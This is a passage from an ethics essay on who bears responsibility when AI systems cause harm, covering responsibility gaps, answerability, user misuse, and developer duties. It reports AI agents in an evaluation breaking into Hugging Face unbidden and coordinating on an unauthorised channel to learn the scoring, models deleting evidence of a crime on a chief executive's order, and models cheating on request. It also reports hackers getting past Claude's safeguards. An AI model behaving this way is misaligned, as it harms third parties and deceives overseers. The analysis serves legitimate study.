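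The aircraft in this example is not a tool-like system. Sparrow says that a missile that only finds its own way to a target raises no new ethical questions, but he doubts that the distinction will last. Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. But armies want uncrewed weapons mainly to avoid losing their own soldiers and to save money, and he thinks the same pressures will push them to let these weapons choose targets and open fire. As battles become faster, a human operator may even be a disadvantage.

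John Danaher describes a related problem in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). When something causes serious harm, people want to punish whoever did it. As robots cause more of the harm, there will often be nobody they can properly punish, because a robot is not a fitting subject of punishment and the people behind it may have done nothing to deserve it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* credits Sparrow with the fullest version of the objection that nobody is left to punish, which it also attributes to Matthias and Danaher, among others. One danger is that people will punish someone anyway, perhaps the manager at the letting agency, because her signature is on the refusal.

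### Recklessness and accident

Köhler replies that "unpredictable" can mean two things. It can mean that nobody can predict what a system will do at all. This is harmless in a chess engine, which makes moves that no human could foresee. But it is reckless to send an armed robot into combat without being able to predict whether or how it will carry out its task. Someone who does so is responsible for what happens because she knew that she could not predict it.

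In other cases a system is reliable, but nobody can completely rule out a bad result, as with a well-trained attack dog or a well-tested car. The user who knowingly takes the risk is often responsible if something goes wrong, depending on how large the risk was, how bad the harm was, and whether the designers did their part. If the risk was low, the harm was not too great and everyone took due care, Köhler calls the result an accident. Nobody is or ought to be responsible for it, so it is not a responsibility gap, which requires that someone ought to be responsible.

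Matthias anticipated and rejected an appeal to known risks. He says that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, this does not rule out errors, so it does not help us to assign responsibility. He is right that nobody could have predicted from such a figure that this executive would miss her meeting. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, as the driver with epilepsy was.

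Another of Matthias's examples supports Köhler. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars when it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. Matthias says nobody is responsible for such an accident and society bears the cost, and he does not consider this a threat to morality. It is hard to see why this would become a threat if the vehicle had learned to steer itself and everyone involved had taken due care.

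The difference may be one of frequency, since Sparrow tolerates accidents only as exceptions, while Matthias expects uncontrolled machine behaviour to become common. But if a kind of harm is common, people can learn to expect it. An agency that knows its program regularly confuses applicants with the same surname can't keep using it and call each mistake an accident. That leaves harms that are rare or that nobody could have discovered in time.

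In *Responsibility for killer robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that people lack control. He argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that she can be responsible because she is in command. An officer who does not choose a weapon's targets may still decide whether it flies, where and for how long. Köhler considers this reply similar to his own and notes that it keeps the usual assumption that responsibility requires control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* instead drops the requirement of control over events already under way. It compares the commander to an officer who arms a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible even though he could no longer control what the child did.

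According to the same chapter, however, relying on a machine can reduce responsibility. Suppose a soldier orders a drone to fire at someone it has identified as a terror suspect, but a manufacturing defect has led it to the wrong person. Most people would hold the soldier less responsible than if he had shot the person with a pistol, since he acted on information from the drone. The branch manager is like this soldier if she sees only the program's summaries. She can still be responsible for relying on them if that was her decision. If the agency's owners told her to sign off sixty applications in an hour, much of the responsibility is theirs.

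These replies apply less easily to Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers, because he describes the aircraft as acting on ends of its own. Köhler would say that the people who sent it were using it as an instrument. In the later *Robots and respect*, Sparrow says much depends on whether the robot does the killing or is only the means by which the people who deploy it kill. If it is only the means, whether such weapons fail to respect the enemy depends on conventions about what respect requires. He still thinks an objection based on convention is enough to justify a ban.

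Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever happens. This would give the victims someone to turn to. But promising to take the blame for a massacre does not make a general guilty of it, though it can give her a duty to explain, to make amends and perhaps to resign.

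### Answerability without fault

A duty to explain may exist even without a promise. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who put AI agents to work are answerable for harm even if they are not at fault. They build on Maximilian Kiener's earlier account of strict moral answerability. "Strict" comes from law, where a strict offence does not require intention, recklessness or negligence.

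Their example is the head of a research group whose AI agent manages her correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. She did not foresee this and had no control over the individual refusals. But as the students' supervisor she had a duty to guard against neglecting them, and she had a chance to do so by giving the agent suitable instructions and inspecting its work. The students can therefore demand an answer from her.

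She can answer by justifying the refusals, which means showing that they were right. She can concede that they were wrong but offer an excuse, for example that she could not reasonably have known that her instructions were inadequate. She can also deny that the agent caused the harm, argue that guarding against it was not part of her role, or apologise. Baum and colleagues say that she can still be blamed if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. The students are still owed an answer even if she cannot reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting.

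The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what she did. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm is enough. His reply is persuasive, but it depends on how broadly we describe the type. If the type is "harm to students", which covers almost any mishap, the head of the group would nearly always have had such an opportunity. If it is as narrow as "refusals that pile up because students write at short notice", she might have had none. The case of John and the treadmill raised the same difficulty about how specifically a person must foresee harm.

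Strict answerability may only give the responsibility gap a new name. Matthias and Sparrow seem to ask whom we can blame, and knowing who owes an explanation does not answer that question. Baum and colleagues claim to close the gap only with respect to accountability, and they leave open who must compensate the victims. Danaher's retribution gap also remains, because a person who has done nothing wrong does not deserve punishment merely because she has to explain herself.

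Still, explanation was part of the original problem. Matthias says that to judge someone responsible is to think either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she is a proper target of attitudes such as resentment. Sparrow wants the relatives of the dead to receive an answer. Strict answerability therefore closes part of the gap, but it does not give the relatives everything that Sparrow thinks they are entitled to. The commander could explain why she sent the aircraft and what she did to prevent a massacre, but she could not give the reasons for killing these soldiers, because the reasons were not hers.

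Köhler's reply to the question of blame is convincing in cases where nobody was at fault. If everyone took due care, nobody deserves blame, and there is no gap to close. But under his reply alone, a family that lost a flat through an undetectable error would be told only that it was an accident. Strict answerability adds that the agency owes them an explanation and must say what precautions it took, so the two replies work better together than either does alone.

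*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a remaining gap in responsibility would not necessarily be a disaster. Punishment helps to prevent further wrongs and affirms the victim's dignity, but a programmer can also prevent wrongs by repairing the system, and a funeral can express a dead soldier's worth. The point about repair is a good one, but a funeral cannot replace an explanation to the relatives of why the soldier died.

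An answer may also be worth very little, since the agency could send every rejected applicant the same letter saying that it takes fairness seriously. Baum and colleagues can reply that a bad answer opens the way to blame, but this helps only if someone can judge the answer and act on it. On their view, the agency also cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the developer, because the user and the developer can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

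### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation, which tested how well its agents could carry out tasks such as breaking into computer systems. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them. OpenAI's account is in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

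METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

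It is doubtful whether these agents were still supervised instruments. Nyholm defines a supervised agent as one that works within a limited domain under someone who can stop it or take over. The agents had left the domain of the test. OpenAI could take steps to contain them once it knew about the attack, but it found out a week after the attack had ended, when Hugging Face had already made it public. Someone who could stop an agent but doesn't know that she should is not really supervising it. At least during the attack, the agents were not tool-like either, because nobody was effectively checking what they did.

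This seems to be a problem for Köhler, whose argument assumes supervised agency. But a guard dog that escapes through a hole in the fence is also unsupervised, and that doesn't excuse its owner. The norms for using an instrument include keeping it under control, so a user may have to answer for losing control of it. The five percent example doesn't depend on supervision either, since the random machine may run without any. Köhler's conclusion can therefore still hold if we apply it to the decisions to run the evaluation and how to contain the agents.

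OpenAI made those decisions, as both the developer and the deployer. It is harder to say whether it was reckless or had an accident. The general kind of harm was foreseeable, because agents that are good at breaking into systems might break into the wrong ones. If OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, it had presumably thought of something like this. It may have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would work together through an unauthorised channel. That would excuse OpenAI only if its precautions were good enough for the risks it did know about. Tracing the attack took a week, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring was not good enough but does not by itself prove recklessness.

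The incident also casts doubt on Köhler's assumption that users have more control over AI than over animals and can assess its risks better. He infers from this that stricter norms apply to AI users. But a police officer usually notices when her dog bites someone, whereas OpenAI did not notice in time even though it had built the agents and was running the test. The norms should probably be strict anyway, because someone who cannot watch an agent closely has to be more careful before starting it.

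Strict answerability is harder to apply here because Baum and colleagues developed their account for a single person who supervises one or more AI systems. They exclude cases where several agents negotiate with each other or an institution is in charge, and the attack on Hugging Face involved both. One can still extend the main idea, since OpenAI had an opportunity to take precautions and Hugging Face is entitled to an explanation, which OpenAI's report provides at least in part. But a company can only answer through its staff, so someone has to establish who approved the test and who should have been watching.

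### An agent without an owner

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. It keeps running for years after its owner's death and then causes harm. Nobody is using it as an instrument any more, so Köhler's norms for users do not apply to anyone alive. The owner may have been at fault for setting up such an agent without arranging for someone to take it over. But unlike OpenAI, which still existed and could publish a report, he can no longer explain or repair anything.

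The dead owner may have met all the conditions for blame, so this need not be a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a similar example, in which someone steps in chewing gum on the pavement and the person who dropped it is to blame but long gone.

Leibo and colleagues find a remedy in maritime law. When a ship causes damage and its owners are abroad or hide behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and order its sale to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or shut down its software. Neither measure requires believing that a ship or an AI agent is conscious. Victims might be compensated, but they would not get an explanation from anyone who owes them one. An owner who wants to leave an agent running should therefore name a successor who can answer for it, or make sure that it stops when the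 owner dies.

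## Users who deliberately misuse AI

A user's responsibility looks clearest when she wants something wrong done and tells an AI system to do it. If the negotiator at the letting agency orders the ranking program to put benefit claimants at the bottom, she controls her action and understands its significance. But users can often get the same result less openly by setting a goal and letting the system choose how to reach it. They can also avoid finding out what it did. Whether they are as much to blame as someone who gives an explicit order depends on what they intended, knew or suspected.

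### States of mind

A crime normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act, according to a Mondaq guide for American lawyers. Lawyers distinguish several such states, and the distinctions are useful in ethics too.

A person intends a result if she acts in order to bring it about. The negotiator intends to exclude benefit claimants if that is the purpose of her instruction. She acts knowingly if she has some other purpose but is aware that she is excluding them. For example, she might tell the program to reject everyone without a salary because she wants a short list, while realising that this rules out most claimants. Under most American criminal statutes, she need only have been aware of the relevant facts, even if she did not know that her conduct was illegal.

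Recklessness is consciously taking a serious risk without a good reason. The negotiator is reckless if she has read that the program marks claimants down and uses it anyway without checking. If the risk never occurs to her, she is at most careless. Recklessness can be hard to prove. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the danger and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

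Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding learning a fact that would make one's conduct wrongful. Suppose the negotiator notices that her shortlists never include anyone on benefits. The program has a page showing the reasons for each score, but she never opens it, so that she can say she didn't know. According to Mondaq, prosecutors can use such avoidance to establish a guilty state of mind.

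The negotiator's ignorance does not excuse her, even though she really does not know and her suspicion might be false. Ignorance excuses people when they had no fair chance to act on the truth, and she turned down her chance. She is also worse than John if laziness was his only reason for throwing away the gym's booklet unread, since she avoids the information because of what she might learn. Her conduct is at least reckless, and the stronger her suspicion, the closer it comes to knowing wrongdoing.

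### Innocent agency

English law treats someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime as the perpetrator, and the person used is called an innocent agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who compares the innocent agent to a puppet. An agent may be innocent because she is under ten, is insane, or does not know what she is taking part in.

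In the old case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. She had done nothing wrong, but the court convicted him of murdering the child. A mistaken belief can also make an agent innocent. In Cogan and Leak, a husband who knew that his wife did not consent persuaded a friend to have sex with her by leading him to believe that she did. The courts held the husband guilty, but ultimately did not hold the friend guilty of rape.

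The law may not need the doctrine of innocent agency for machines. Krook notes that the law currently treats AI as software or property, which cannot act in the legal sense. On that view, a user who has an AI system send fraudulent emails sends them herself, just as if she had printed and mailed them. Krook classes such a user as an accessory or a conspirator. Neither label fits well, because a machine cannot commit a crime or agree to one, and an accessory helps with someone else's crime while a conspirator agrees with someone else to commit one. Innocent agency fits better if one wants to say that the system did something, since it still makes the user the perpetrator.

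The moral reasoning behind the doctrine applies easily to AI. The poisoner is responsible for the death because he had the lethal plan and nobody else made a free and informed choice to carry it out. The same is true of a user who causes harm through a system that cannot be a moral agent. This reasoning agrees with the verdict on the adult who robs a bank through a child and, like Köhler's explanation, does not depend on a shared intention.

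Unlike the poisoner's wife, who would presumably have thrown the apple away if she had known about the poison, a language model may have all the relevant information and carry out the order anyway. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told models to monitor staff messages at a fictional financial firm, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, had gone to meet the chief executive in the basement and was now bleeding there. The chief executive then asked the models to delete the employee's messages. Several models did so after writing that the messages pointed to fraud and violence.

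Rivasseau describes these models as choosing "consciously", but a transcript cannot establish that. They clearly did not lack the relevant information. If they were innocent, they were innocent like a small child who can repeat that stealing is wrong but is not yet responsible for a theft. If such a model did turn out to be a moral agent, it would be the user's accomplice, and she would be no less guilty.

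A second difference is that an AI system, unlike a puppet, may commit a crime that the user did not ask for. Krook thinks that a user who orders one crime is responsible for a larger one of the same kind if she foresaw it as possible, but not for an unrelated crime that she neither intended nor foresaw. He cites a 1985 case, Chan Wing-siu, for the rule about foresight. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in R v Jogee in 2016 and now treats foresight only as evidence of intention.

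Foresight matters more in ethics than this suggests. Someone who starts a fraud with a system that she knows might take it further is risking other people's money for the sake of a crime, which cannot justify the risk. She is to blame for recklessness even if she did not intend the larger fraud, just as the poisoner is to blame for poisoning his child even though he did not choose the child as his victim.

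### Dishonesty when people delegate

Most users are not poisoners or fraudsters. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on how ordinary people behave when an AI system could cheat for them. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

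Many of the experiments used the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported only sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts some dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport.

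In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple machine in one of three ways. In a second study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Entered each result | About 95% |
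| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes too high, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could do so without giving explicit instructions to cheat. They explain this partly by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is two, report six" can hardly avoid seeing that she is being dishonest, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine worked out the rest. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall so far in the group that wrote rules. These participants had to state the lie in full, so vagueness cannot explain why they cheated more than people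 who reported the rolls themselves, and delegation itself seems to have some effect.

For the dial figure, the researchers counted every one of the seven settings except full accuracy as cheating. A person who moved the dial one notch from full accuracy therefore counts as dishonest, although she may have cheated by only a few cents. However, the main results also held when the researchers looked at the numbers reported instead of sorting people into groups, and a large minority of participants turned the dial all the way to profit.

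The dial is also clearer than it looks. One end was labelled "accuracy" and the other "profit", so participants could see that they were trading one for the other, and a machine that reports die rolls can increase profit only by misreporting them. The results were similar when the labels mentioned only profit. So most of these participants probably understood what they were asking for.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they behaved much as they had with rules. In a study with 390 people, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a repeat of the study with a tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83% of it and humans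 85%. The experiments show that people ask machines for cheating they would not do themselves, and do so far more often when they can state only a goal. They do not show that AI makes people much more willing to ask someone else to cheat. Since nobody used the dial to instruct another human, we also cannot tell how much of its effect is due to the machine.

### Obedience and guardrails

Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded to dishonest orders than to honest ones. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and offered them five cents for each report that matched what the person giving the instructions wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. Even so, only 42% of human agents fully carried out orders to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93% for the language model GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%.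 When the instructions were honest, both humans and GPT-4 followed them more than 96% of the time in the die-roll task. In the tax game, humans followed honest instructions 90% of the time and GPT-4 94%.

The researchers also tested guardrails, which were short messages meant to prevent cheating. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each one either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 became mostly honest with all six combinations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating in the die-roll task unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, milder guardrails in that position also worked for most models.

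In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview about the research, *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan calls it a paradox to rely on users to add a sentence forbidding cheating, because those who want to cheat are unlikely to add it. Software can add the sentence automatically, as the researchers did, so this problem is smaller than it seems. A harder problem is that the sentence has to name the particular kind of cheating, so someone must think of it in advance.

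The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on newer models, but related tests suggest that obedience now varies widely between models. In January 2026, Rivasseau gave his scenario to 16 models ten times each, and they deleted the evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Gemini 3 Pro deleted it in nine of its ten runs, while GPT-5.2 never did and tried to get help for the injured man every time. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 59% of 49 hazardous tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%, though GPT-5 often complied only in part.

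In all ten runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to delete the evidence, although it had obeyed 98% of orders to cheat at dice. This may be because models refuse more readily when the wrong is serious and obvious. If so, a user who wants help with petty dishonesty, such as a flattering reference for a bad tenant, may be refused less often than one who wants to cover up a violent crime. But Rivasseau used only one scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test.

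### Whether vagueness lessens blame

Suppose the negotiator does not want tenants on benefits but would rather not put this in writing. She asks the program for tenants who "won't be any trouble", expecting it to mark claimants down. When it does, she has caused a wrong without ordering it. Rahwan compares this kind of instruction to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

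She is not clearly less to blame than if she had given the order openly. The result was less certain, because the program could have taken "trouble" to mean loud parties, but she chose those words because she expected them to work. Similarly, a person who shoots at someone from far away intends to hit him, even if she may well miss.

A better argument is that she still has some scruples. In the die-roll experiments, about a quarter of the people who had to write rules asked for cheating, compared with about 85% of those who had the dial. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, many of those who used the dial to ask for cheating would probably not have written a rule asking for it. They seem less hardened than someone who would have cheated either way.

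Scruples count in a person's favour when they restrain her, but the negotiator's changed only how she gave the instruction, and the claimants still lose the flat. Her reluctance to write the order down also suggests that she knew it was wrong, so she cannot plead moral ignorance. If she wanted and expected the result, she is as much to blame as if she had asked for it directly.

She may even be more to blame, because she has also made it harder to hold her to account. The agency owes rejected applicants an explanation, but she has worded her instruction so that nobody can tell what she meant. Rahwan points out that we can't tell from a log containing the words "maximize my profit" whether the user had an innocent goal or was hinting that the system should cheat. This ambiguity makes guilt harder to prove, but a user who was hinting is no less guilty. Caution is still warranted, since an innocent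 user may have typed the same words.

Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online who may not know what they are part of. When the user checks on it weeks later, she is shocked. Krook concludes that nobody may be criminally liable except any hired helpers who knew about the scheme, because neither the user nor the developer intended the crime.

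A user can also be to blame for harm she did not intend. If she knew that the agent might break the law and let it run unwatched for weeks, she was reckless. If this never occurred to her, she may still have been careless, because she did not need to know much about AI to know that many quick ways of making money are illegal. When she gives an employee a vague instruction, she can usually count on his conscience, or at least his fear of prison, to keep him within the law. Many of the human agents in the experiments refused to cheat even when refusing cost them money. If she cannot count on a machine to refuse, she has to set the limits herself.

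Setting limits can take very little effort. *CheatBench* (2026) measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks where honesty is expected but the instructions don't mention it. Adding "Don't cheat" to the instructions reduced the average cheating score from 47.4% to 2.8% for GPT-6 Astra and from 46.0% to 13.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, so a user of that model would also have to check its work. Models also differed in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. Few users will know these figures, but someone who does and still leaves out the warning has a poor excuse if the agent cheats.

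People delegate partly to avoid specifying each step, so a vague instruction is not always a fault. A request to summarise a reference, for example, needs no warning against fraud. A vague instruction becomes a fault when the user has reason to think that an easy way to reach the goal is wrongful and does not rule it out. "Fill the flat by Friday, whatever it takes" is such an instruction if the program can write the advertisement and answer questions about damp, because it could lie about the flat's condition.

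Nils Köbis, who led the research with Rahwan, mentions follow-up work by Neele Engelmann in which people were less likely to misuse a setting when it was called "maximize cheating" than when it was called "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse. This suggests that users could test an instruction by asking whether they would still give it if it named the means they expect the system to use. If they would not, they should change it.

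### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its model Claude for cyber espionage. According to Krook's summary, the campaign had thirty targets around the world and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers chose the targets and got around Claude's safeguards. Claude then did most of the work largely on its own, including analysing the targets' systems and extracting data. Krook thinks this work would otherwise have taken a whole team of human hackers. This description depends on Anthropic's account of how criminals used its own product.

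The hackers are responsible for the attack, even though Claude did most of the work, because they decided that these organisations should be attacked and set the attack in motion. They can properly be said to have broken into the systems by means of Claude. If responsibility depended on the amount of work done, most of it would belong to nobody, since Claude cannot be responsible. The poisoner's wife also did more than her husband to bring the apple to the child, but he was responsible for the poisoning.

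*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) supports this conclusion by analogy with the liability of people who act through representatives. A user who delegates authority to an autonomous system remains responsible for its foreseeable actions and can never pass this responsibility entirely to the model's provider. The paper also notes that agents that select their own targets raise the question of whether they have the freedom that moral responsibility requires, but this question hardly arises here because people selected the targets. The case is also much simpler than the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered.

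The hackers also got around the safeguards, which is further evidence against them. A vague goal may be innocent, but people rarely defeat a safety measure by accident. They often do it by pretending, for instance, that the request is part of a story. If the hackers deceived Claude about their purpose, it was like the wife with the apple, and if it had all the facts, it was more like the child in the bank robbery. The hackers are responsible either way. Anthropic may also be at fault if its safeguards were too weak, but that would not excuse the hackers.

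The hackers would be harder to judge if Claude had gone on to attack an organisation that was not on their list. They would still be to blame if they had foreseen this and let Claude continue, or if they had deliberately avoided checking what it was doing.

Using Claude also changed who could have stopped the campaign. In a large team of human hackers, someone might have refused to take part or gone to the police, just as about half of the human agents refused to cheat at dice. Replacing the team with a model removes many of these people, and the few who remain cannot say they were only one of many. A member of the group who only rented the servers might claim to have been an innocent agent. He would have a good defence if the others had lied to him, but not if he had guessed what the servers were for and deliberately avoided asking.

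## What developers owe when misuse is foreseeable

The hackers who used Claude for espionage were to blame for the attack, but that does not settle whether Anthropic had done enough to prevent it. It is easy to blame a shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just threatened his brother, because the shopkeeper knows what this customer is about to do. Developers know that some of their users will do harm, but they usually do not know which ones.

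Late in 2025, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualised images without the women's consent. The people who typed the requests did wrong. xAI built the image generator and ran it on its own computers, though it did not choose the victims or ask for the images. Whether it shares responsibility depends on what it could foresee, how much its system added to what users could already do, how much stopping them would have burdened everyone else, and how much control it had kept over the system.

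### The intended-purpose rule

A simpler rule would hold the designer responsible for the intended use and the user responsible for every other use. Yuval Temam, a doctoral researcher, defends a version of this rule for ordinary artefacts in 4TU.Ethics' *Responsible AI* (2025). If a bread knife snaps while someone is cutting a loaf, the manufacturer is responsible, but if the user stabs someone with it, the user is responsible. Under this rule, both sides know in advance what they must answer for, and the manufacturer does not have to test the knife for everything that someone might do with it.

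People regularly use products for purposes other than the intended one. They stand on chairs to change light bulbs, and if a chair collapses under a standing adult, the manufacturer's claim that chairs are for sitting is a poor excuse. American product liability law covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, as the free-speech organisation FIRE explains in an essay on lawsuits against AI developers.

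The rule also goes wrong when the intended purpose is itself bad. Some apps exist only to remove the clothes from people in photographs. If such an app works as designed, Temam's version makes the user solely responsible, because it holds designers responsible only when the product fails at its purpose. But the designer built the app so that people would make these images, so the designer and the user are both responsible. A rule that assigns each case to only one of them doesn't allow for shared responsibility.

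General-purpose models create a further problem because they have no single intended purpose. xAI would have to answer for every sexualised image if it described Grok's purpose as doing whatever users ask, but for none of them if it described the purpose as helping with lawful tasks. The model and its safeguards would be the same either way, so the description cannot determine what xAI is responsible for. Temam himself doubts that the rule works for modern AI, because these systems infer a purpose from each request, nobody fully understands how they do so, and their design never seems to be finished.

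A model's stated purpose also matters little in German criminal law, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how the law would treat people who supply an image model that someone else uses to make child sexual abuse material. It makes no difference whether the supplier describes the model as general-purpose or as a tool for furniture catalogues or advertisements with people in them. The description counts only if it mentions nudity, which can help to prove that the supplier intended to assist the crime.

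The rule works better for a narrow product. If the letting agency uses the ranking program to choose between job applicants, the agency is mainly responsible for the result. But a negotiator who tells the program to put benefit claimants last is still to blame, even though she is using it to rank tenants, as its designer intended.

### How foreseeable the misuse was

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service, which runs on the developer's own computers and takes requests from users. It can also publish the model's weights, the parameters adjusted during training. Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer never sees their requests.

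In both cases, the developer can foresee kinds of misuse long before it can foresee any particular act. Anyone who released an image editor in 2025 could predict that people would use it to undress women, because apps that did this were already widespread. Predicting a kind of misuse is enough to create a duty to take precautions, though refusing a particular customer usually requires knowing something about that customer.

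Experts have less excuse than others for failing to foresee misuse. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that a model's supplier may claim to have trusted that nobody would use it to make illegal images, but a court may not believe this of someone who knows how people use such models. They add that forbidding such images in the terms of use does not protect the supplier from criminal liability, and may even be evidence that the supplier foresaw the risk and accepted it.

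Using the clause as evidence against a developer that took the trouble to forbid the misuse is less unfair than it seems, because the clause is good evidence only that the developer foresaw the risk. Whether the developer also accepted the risk depends on what else it did, and one that also built effective safeguards can point to them. Leaving the clause out would not help much, since a developer that avoids writing down a risk it suspects is in the same position as the negotiator who never opens the page of reasons.

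Some kinds of misuse become more foreseeable as they become easier to commit. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that older tools for breaking into computers required training, which limited how many people could use them. AI agents take far less skill to use, so a developer can no longer assume that most users are professionals.

A developer that hosts its model receives complaints after release and can examine its logs, so a general prediction of misuse can turn into knowledge that particular accounts are misusing the model. Once women had complained publicly about Grok's images, xAI could not treat the misuse as only a possibility. A developer that publishes its model's weights learns much less after release and therefore has to think further ahead. It should expect, for example, that some people will try to train the refusals out of the model.

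### What the system added

If a wrongdoer could have done the same thing just as easily without the AI system, its developer contributed less to the harm. This doesn't excuse knowingly helping him. A shopkeeper who knows that a customer plans to stab someone should refuse to sell him a knife, even if there is another shop next door. But when a developer is deciding which precautions to take against unknown users, it matters how much harm each precaution would prevent.

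Researchers have tried to measure this for biological weapons. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the first group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the second, so the models did not help novices complete the whole process.

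These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit or a slight disadvantage.

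The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a well-funded group with trained staff can use advice that a novice cannot carry out in the lab. However, the system card is a company's assessment of its own product, whereas the trial compared people who had the models with people who did not. A developer can therefore cite the trial as evidence about novices and older models, but not as a reason to release a current model without safeguards.

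The contribution is easier to see in computer crime. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reports that one tool for automated break-ins became 16 to 25 times more successful when its makers switched to models from late 2025 or later. In July 2026, researchers documented the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. But abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google indicate that most attackers use models to speed up familiar work, and rarely for new kinds of attack.

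Grok mainly made sexualised images easier to fake. Someone with editing skills could always do it, but with Grok anyone could do it by typing a sentence. The ranking program mostly gives a prejudiced negotiator a way to hide what she did. It adds much less to what she can do, since she could sort sixty forms by hand in an afternoon.

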